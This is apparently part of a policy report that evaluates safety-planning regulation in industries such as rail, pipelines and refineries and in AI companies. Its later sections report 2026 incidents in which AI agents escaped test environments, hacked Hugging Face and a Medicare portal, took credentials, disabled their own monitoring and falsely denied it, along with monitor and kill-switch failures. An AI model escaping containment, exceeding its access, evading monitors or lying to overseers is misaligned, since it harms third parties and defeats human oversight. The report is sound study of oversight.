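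The rule also required operators to examine every covered section by December 2012, using approved methods that mainly find corrosion and flaws in the metal. The best results were therefore against failures that these compulsory physical tests could detect. Like the results from food safety, this suggests that an AI company's plan will do most to reduce the dangers that its tests can find.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

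Sometimes a firm's own experts identify the danger and propose the right remedy, but managers do not carry it out. On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe broke at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Vapour from the pipe engulfed 19 workers and then caught fire. All 19 escaped. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron specialists had made at least six recommendations over the previous ten years to inspect this piping more thoroughly or replace it with a more resistant metal. Chevron did not effectively act on them. Federal and state rules already required the refinery to analyse its hazards, and its analysis of this unit listed safeguards against corrosion. But the people who wrote it assumed the safeguards worked and did not evaluate them.

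Workers noticed the pipe leaking more than two hours before it broke. Employees had the authority to stop unsafe work, yet the unit was still running when the pipe failed. Northfork's shift supervisor might similarly hesitate to stop an agent that was behaving oddly.

California kept its planning rule for refineries but made it much more specific from October 2017. Refineries must now review how each process can damage equipment, such as by corrosion, and consider safer designs. A company that rejects a safety recommendation must document why, and the rule accepts only certain reasons. The operator in charge of a unit must have the authority to shut it down. These changes closely address the failures at Richmond, but their effect will be hard to measure because California has few refineries and major accidents are rare.

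At MMA, warnings reached people who lacked the knowledge or the authority to act on them. The engineer told a traffic controller that the locomotive was smoking, and they agreed to leave it until morning. After the fire, the company could not reach anyone who knew about locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. MMA also had a toll-free number for reporting safety concerns, but its staff did not use it.

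### Checking the file instead of the work

An outside inspector might have caught these failures, but the Auditor General of Canada found in 2013 that Transport Canada was doing only a fraction of the checks it had planned. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's summary of the findings, *Oversight of Rail Safety*, Transport Canada completed or nearly completed 14 audits of safety management systems over three years, 26 percent of its own minimum. It had estimated that it needed 20 auditors for this work but had ten qualified inspectors available.

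During the same period the regulator did no audits of VIA Rail, which carries about four million passengers a year, although inspectors did visit, according to a committee hearing transcript on openparliament.ca. The Auditor General said at the same hearing that he had examined the regulator's work and had not assessed whether the railways' systems were working. His findings are therefore good evidence of weak checking, but they do not show how safe the railways were.

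Transport Canada was checking much more by the time his office looked again. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Independent Auditor’s Report* of 2021, the department said it had audited every operating railway at least once in four years. But these audits still tested whether a railway's system complied with the regulations, not whether it made the railway safer. Reviews had been urging the department to assess effectiveness since 2007. The office's summary, *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety*, rates the department's progress on this point as unsatisfactory.

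The 2021 audit also shows how much harder it is to correct a management system than a physical fault. The auditors examined 66 inspections that had found problems, and Transport Canada had confirmed a correction after 61 of them. It had confirmed that the railway corrected every problem after only 10 of 24 audits of safety management systems from the same two years. The auditors considered this reasonable because problems with a management system are broader and more complex.

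Transport Canada could not show whether its work had made railways safer, or even whether it had improved their compliance. Canada had 1,245 rail accidents in 2019, 17 percent above the average for the previous ten years, but rail traffic had also grown. Of the 72 people who died, 66 were trespassers or died at crossings, where a railway's internal planning has limited influence. These totals do not show whether planning worked. Transport Canada has since reported hiring five audit specialists and committing to audit every railway at least every five years.

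The pipeline study also found a problem that more inspections would not solve. State inspectors worked through a 132-page list of questions, and one told the NTSB that this was "basically a paper audit". Some inspectors felt they knew too little to dispute what an operator's specialists told them. In a voluntary survey, only 3 of 22 state inspectors said their state had standard follow-up questions for probing the operator's data. An inspection took an average of three days to prepare and eight to carry out, and some inspectors did it alone.

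The NTSB attributed part of this difficulty to the planning rule. The regulator had kept its requirements vague so that operators could choose their own methods, which left inspectors to judge each choice with little guidance. AI regulators will face a worse version of this problem if each developer uses its own tests and its own definition of unacceptable risk. The NTSB suggested that centralized specialists could make the hardest judgements more consistently. This should be easier when overseeing a few AI developers than hundreds of pipeline operators.

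### Why a firm settles for paper

Inquiries show that people ignored a plan, but they often attribute this only to a weak "safety culture". Interviews and surveys explain the motives more fully. A plan is easy to write and easy for outsiders to see, but following it takes time every day, and outsiders rarely see whether anyone does.

In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair used interviews in the Australian mining industry to find that head office could introduce a sophisticated safety system and still change little at some of its mines. Where workers distrusted managers, or site managers distrusted head office, people tended to comply only superficially. A miner who expects managers to use an incident report against him has good reason to leave out anything damaging, and the system then fills with records that make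 the mine look safe.

Distrust of this kind would be particularly damaging at Northfork, because its plan depends on operators admitting that they are out of practice or that they approved the agent's actions without reading them. A regulator can require the company to collect such reports, but cannot easily convince operators that it is safe to be honest. Whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 help in extreme cases, but they do less for an operator who only expects to lose a promotion.

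Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their systems for complying with competition and consumer law. Many had adopted only parts of a compliance system, but those that had been through an enforcement case tended to have adopted more, which suggests that outside pressure matters. Businesses with formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, but so did those with committed managers and more resources. These findings are less bleak than those of the accident inquiries, partly because the survey included firms where nothing had gone wrong. They may also be too favorable because the businesses were reporting on themselves, and managers are unlikely to dismiss a system they have paid for.

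Courts can strengthen firms' incentive to adopt written policies without making sure they work. Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand US federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure as a sign that an employer had behaved fairly, without asking whether it worked. Employers had developed these policies and procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures, while the law was vague about what compliance meant, and courts gradually accepted the employers' interpretation.

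Something similar could happen with AI. Under SB 1047, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety plan with those of similar developers. If all the plans had been equally thin, the developer's might have looked reasonable. Employment cases differ from AI accidents in many ways, and a judge may well examine a plan more closely after a disaster than after a disputed dismissal. The risk is greatest while the law leaves the industry to define good practice.

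### Did planning fail, or only its enforcement?

Supporters of planning rules can reply that the fault in these cases lay with poor enforcement rather than planning itself. Wendy Tadros, who chaired Canada's safety board, made a similar argument after Lac-Mégantic. Claims Journal (2014) reports her saying that a safety management system on paper is not enough and that regulators should audit these systems in depth. In AJOT's *Canada didn’t audit railway adequately before disaster*, she adds that Transport Canada knew about some of MMA's problems but did not always follow up. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) was still tracking its recommendation for deeper audits more than a decade later.

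Much of the evidence supports this reply. Transport Canada did not audit MMA's system for seven years, and an official who read BP's plan carefully would have questioned its mention of walruses. Poor enforcement also weakened the prescriptive rule at MMA. Inspectors had repeatedly found badly secured trains there since 2005, and the problem remained on the night of the accident.

This explanation fits another railway less well. In 2002 Transport Canada found that Rail America, in its Ontario region, had no process for assessing risk or auditing itself. Audits in 2005, 2006 and 2011 found that the company was still not completing risk assessments or internal audits. Officials began preparing an order in 2007 to make it do so. They gave up in 2012 after concluding that they could require a railway to write adequate procedures but not to follow them. More audits would only have repeated the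 finding, because the defect was in the law. According to the Auditor General's 2021 report, railways must now follow their systems as well as develop them.

SB 53 avoids that defect, but Montana's *Right to Compute Act* may share it, so officials there could end up where Ontario's did.

The flexibility that is the main reason to choose a planning rule also makes plans hard to judge, which is why inspectors struggled in the pipeline study. A government that counts this flexibility as a benefit should also count the expert inspectors it requires as a cost. If it is unwilling to pay for them, it should expect many firms not to carry out their plans. Canada comes closest to a test of better enforcement. Its regulator did many more railway audits after 2013 but never measured their effect, so nobody knows whether they made railways safer.

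In *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014), Canada's safety board called for additional physical defences against runaway trains as well as better audits. The siding next to the parked oil train already had one such defence, a derail, which sits on the rail and knocks runaway cars off the track before they can reach the main line. MMA was using that siding to store other cars, so the oil train stood on the main line, with no derail between it and the town.

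## Reviews of AI companies' safety plans and disclosures

Most reviewers of AI companies' safety plans had only the documents that the companies chose to publish, whereas railway and pipeline inspectors could examine the track or pipe itself. A low score can therefore mean that a company does little about safety, or that it does a lot but publishes little.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023, longer than any law on frontier models. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for race and sex bias. The employer must also post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

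The auditor compares how often the tool favours each group. If it advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply with the law by publishing that figure.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these disclosures as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5 percent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 percent).

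This does not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have used it in a way that the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its own hiring. An outsider can count the employers that complied but cannot tell which of the others were required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

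The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers need an audit, and 30 of them have tools that score below 0.8. If only ten employers publish, and all ten come from the other 70, no published audit will show a ratio below 0.8. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

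Officials later found that some of the silence was probably non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency kept incomplete records and did little checking unprompted. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

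Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

Whether SB 53 applies to a company depends on computing power and revenue, which makes it harder for companies to argue that they aren't covered. But the law gives them a great deal of discretion over what their safety frameworks contain.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

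*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed a way to grade AI companies' safety frameworks. Only four companies had published one at the time, and another 13 had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to produce one by February 2025. The rubric is meant to assess more than how well a framework is written, and its criteria include whether the company is likely to follow the framework and whether outsiders can examine how it does so.

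*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. The researchers, from the French non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them and who is responsible.

The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a level of capability at which the company would pause development.

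These scores rate only the text of the companies' frameworks. They can show that a framework lacks a numerical limit, which matters because nobody can enforce a limit that hasn't been set. But they don't measure whether the company that scored 35 percent runs its models more safely than the one that scored 8 percent.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. In 2023, 15 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their products before release and protect their models' weights, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers scored each of the 16 companies on public evidence that it had kept each promise. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

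The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence that earned a point. This is another case of null compliance, because a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored the same as one that left them unprotected. Secrecy is more defensible here than in hiring, since describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief.

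### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scoring exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a questionnaire.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
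|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The index assesses companies' conduct and current harms as well as their documents. Its risk assessment section covers the tests companies ran rather than those they promised, and its current harms section includes serious incidents and military use. Even the safety framework grades depend on more than the frameworks' text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, and the reviewers said these companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation.

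Small grade changes between editions mean little. The reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, and the summer edition added indicators on incidents and military use. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect the reviewers' weights or the new indicators as easily as a change in how the company handles risk.

The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. It gives companies credit on one indicator for taking part in its survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. These are only two of 37 indicators and have little effect on the grades, but neither measures how safely a company runs its models. The written findings are more useful than the letter grades because a reader can check a specific criticism against the company's own document.

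### What frameworks promise about stopping a model

Reviewers have paid close attention to pause pledges, in which a company promises to stop developing or releasing new models under certain conditions, but much less to withdrawing a model that customers already use. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether a company can shut down a deployed model or go back to an earlier one, or has practised doing either.

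Some frameworks do cover these steps. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy included a form of rollback, in which the company would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if the deployed model proved too dangerous for its existing safeguards and temporary measures were not enough. Northfork's agent could then keep running, but on a model that Northfork had not tested with the breakers.

xAI's 2025 framework had an unusually direct shutdown clause. If letting a system run would materially increase the chance of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down completely until it had worked out a more targeted response. It would also cut off the user accounts involved and review the event afterwards.

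A text-based score would rightly reward that clause. But the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a deployment decision, and they gave the company an F overall. By contrast, they credited Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response arrangements, although it had no published framework that promised any.

The reviewers were also concerned about who makes the decision. They could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

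### What changed after SB 53

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all voluntarily published safety frameworks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law's main effect on these companies was that they could be penalized for not following their frameworks.

By June 2026 all five had published new or fuller versions, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching American and European deadlines. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but the company now has provisions on loss of control. Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models.

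California's SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use, so it may have encouraged the new text on that subject. The law doesn't mention manipulation, which is one of four risks named in the European code of practice. The two sets of rules arrived within months of each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the new text is due to California.

The other four companies in the index had not published a full framework. Three are Chinese, and the fourth, Mistral, is French. Mistral signed the European code, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office but need not publish them in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework that it hasn't made public.

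The frameworks grew longer, but the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped some of their firmest pledges, which were to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, from early 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that this broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions, and that the company can change the new policy at any time.

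Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls this document weaker than the main policy and says it contains nothing binding on internal use. Even if he is right, the document may comply, because SB 53 does not say how demanding a company's approach to internal risks must be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

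A company that expects to be held only to its legal document has a reason to keep a separate voluntary policy. It can make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and use more cautious wording in the legal one.

However, the law probably wasn't the main reason for the weaker pledges. In April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, a clause that competition explains better than the law does.

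Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that companies were backing away from voluntary commitments before governments had a lasting alternative. California's law was already in force but did not prevent this, because companies can still revise their frameworks.

### Departures from a published framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

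The public framework made this accusation possible, which is a benefit of the law. But the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, a problem that an inspector doesn't have when checking a gas valve against a 30-minute limit.

Outsiders learn more about companies' conduct from their admissions than from their frameworks. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen its models' use for help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* records that the company also disclosed that AI agents had run with access to sensitive resources but without monitoring or restrictions. In one production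 training run, the company had also directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

Reading Anthropic's framework alone would not have revealed these lapses. They show that even a company with the best grade in the index can fail to carry out its safeguards for almost a year. Anthropic isn't necessarily worse than its rivals, because a company that looks less carefully or publishes less will have fewer known lapses. If a regulator punished every admission, companies would soon admit fewer lapses.

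SB 53's reporting duties may not fill the gap either. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards that omission as a mistake.

A company's reports are harder to compare over time when its standards change between them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revisions to two danger thresholds since the previous edition, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to the rules on redaction and review. A new threshold may well be better, but readers must work out which version applied before they can check whether the company kept its promise.

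### METR's reviews from inside

A reviewer with access to private material can check whether a public report gives a fair picture. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its access has varied a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff saw internal documents, received written answers to questions and interviewed employees.

The reviewers saw much less material for the October 2026 review, which used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

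Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its case rested largely on three claims:

- Its models probably could not do much serious harm without someone noticing.
- They were unlikely to have acquired hidden, harmful aims in training.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm they might attempt.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That is a serious flaw in a safety assessment, because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would have produced it when the risk was higher.

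The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about monitoring, which depends on what staff do every day. SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect, for example, trade secrets and security.

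Anthropic's veto matters even though it didn't use it. If companies can block reviews, the public will tend to see mostly favourable ones, much as New Yorkers saw mostly audits with ratios above 0.8. This review was plainly critical, so Anthropic deserves some credit for letting it appear.

METR had wider access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

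By November, METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to trigger closer attention before a danger becomes serious, so a company that doesn't notice its models have crossed it loses time to prepare.

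Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A state auditor with the same access would at least be accountable to someone other than the company.

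Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR non-public information and access to internal models for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. A law could require such access from these four companies and from others that would rather not take part.

For now, inside reviews are the best evidence on how AI companies carry out their plans, but they offer little evidence that the plans prevent harm. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mostly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and a company with no plan would have benefited from the same limits. Anthropic itself says one weakness of its argument is that the relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

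## AI incidents and enforcement in 2026

AI agents escaped from their developers' test environments several times in 2026 and got into other organisations' computers. The developers had already published safety frameworks, so each incident can be studied to see how a safety plan works in practice, much as inquiries have done with railway and pipeline accidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case began during a routine test at OpenAI, in which agents attempted difficult hacking exercises in an environment that the company meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never planned to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards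 so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities.

OpenAI's account gives these dates:

- Late May: an internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet.
- July 5: security staff began investigating after agents caused an outage in an internal system. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed.
- July 8: agents regained internet access.
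- July 10 to 12: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 19: a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests.
- July 21: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also used other people's accounts on four other services and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and mentioned no injuries. The agents were looking for answers to the test, but most of them already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

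OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have prevented the breach. It used them to read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but had not turned them on for these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it set a trading limit but did not connect it to anything that could block an order.

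The late May warning gave OpenAI an earlier chance to act, but the people who saw the agents online did not escalate it effectively. The leaders handling the July outage did not realize that agents had been working together. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. As at Chevron's Richmond refinery, someone inside the firm noticed the problem, but the information did not lead to a decision to stop.

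### Incidents that came to light later

Some incidents took much longer to become public. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

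The right remedy for the delay depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it knew in June, a strict reporting deadline would have helped. If it found the breach only while searching old records after the Hugging Face breach, a deadline that starts at discovery would have changed nothing, and the remedy would have been better monitoring.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News, October 2026). OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents were doing work inside the company, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), so these cases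 are closer to ordinary use than the July breach was.

These incidents also expose a weakness in a common safeguard. METR told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If an agent can turn off the monitor, a plan that depends on the monitor needs a second safeguard that the agent can't reach.

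The published cases don't show whether such incidents became more common in 2026. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). But the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may be based on different definitions. If they aren't, OpenAI has published fewer than a quarter of the cases.

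A company finds more incidents when it looks harder. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs over the summer and found three escapes. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

All the leading American developers had frameworks, and no similar company without one ran the same tests. Escapes happened despite the frameworks, but without a comparison group, the incidents cannot show whether the frameworks made escapes rarer.

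Most of the known cases also happened in testing or internal use. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Northfork's agent would probably be safer than the test agents for that reason. However, OpenAI measured this on a single set of exercises, and Northfork's agent could do damage without escaping from anything, because the utility had already connected it to the breakers.

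### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI immediately restricted its research systems, which slowed its work. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the breach (OpenAI, 2026). "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules" (Axios, August 2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

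By then the company required its reasoning monitors to run during all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule addresses the failure in late May by requiring staff who are unsure to stop the run.

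The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when another research model got around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Detection was much faster in September, although this compares only two incidents, and the September escape was less severe. Containment was still inadequate. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements made after July were insufficient, and the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

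OpenAI responded with a broader pause, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November 2026 post "Managing frontier AI risk". ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. The company decided to abandon the training run that had produced the escape and begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task.

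Frontier training at OpenAI now has no live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found several further weaknesses. Attacking the barriers is a better test than reading a plan because it can reveal routes the planners missed, but OpenAI chose the attackers and judged the results itself.

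The November post also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They give reviewers specific claims to challenge. OpenAI now reviews a model before its staff may use it outside research and again before release.

OpenAI has already delayed a product because of safety tests. The company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set the company back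 by only weeks.

### Plan, publicity, legislators or customers

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standards and gave up a planned release, the clearest case of those standards changing what it did. Its framework had less obvious influence on the July breach. The framework was in force in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet, and testing continued. After the breach, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the two safety committees that advise under the framework, but it does not say which changes they required.

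OpenAI's second stated reason for tightening its safeguards was that it expected the first Astra model to be much better at hacking. Its framework ties stricter safeguards to greater capabilities, so OpenAI might have made some of the changes even without the breach.

Publicity best explains how much OpenAI disclosed. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI discovered its own part in it, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to stay silent. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident". Within three days other AI executives were demanding details. OpenAI then promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). When Hugging Face published its own 23-page report the following week, OpenAI added more information to its first announcement.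 Fortune (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and much of the AI industry to disclose more.

The full report came out on August 26, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out that investigation, which gave the public an outside account of what the agents had done. It did not set out to examine why managers had missed the warnings, a question that matters at least as much for judging OpenAI's plan.

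Legislators probably had little to do with the first changes. SB 53 took effect in January but did not lead OpenAI to monitor these tests, and the August pause came a month before Governor Newsom's executive order on kill switches. The September pause began two days after that order, but the new escape, which happened the day the pause began, is a more likely cause. Politics may have influenced the safety cases and release reviews, since OpenAI announced them after signing the White House accord and receiving a subpoena from California.

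Customers are the group with the least evidence of influence. The breach did not interrupt OpenAI's products, and OpenAI does not attribute any change to a customer's demand in any of its accounts. Large customers may have complained privately, but this case does not support relying on them to discipline a developer whose dangerous work happens before a product reaches them.

The incidents themselves were probably the main cause of the technical changes. Each pause followed an escape, and Anthropic likewise responded to its own incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. But publicity, official pressure and new model capabilities all came within about three months, so no one can separate their effects with confidence.

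OpenAI's response also complicates the idea that a firm adds an expensive safeguard only when a likely penalty makes it worthwhile. The company accepted what it called significant costs and delays before any government had fined it. It may have feared worse incidents or the loss of public trust more than a fine. However, it already had the monitors and had left them off during the tests that needed them most.

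### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). At about the same time, a public interest law group sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16.

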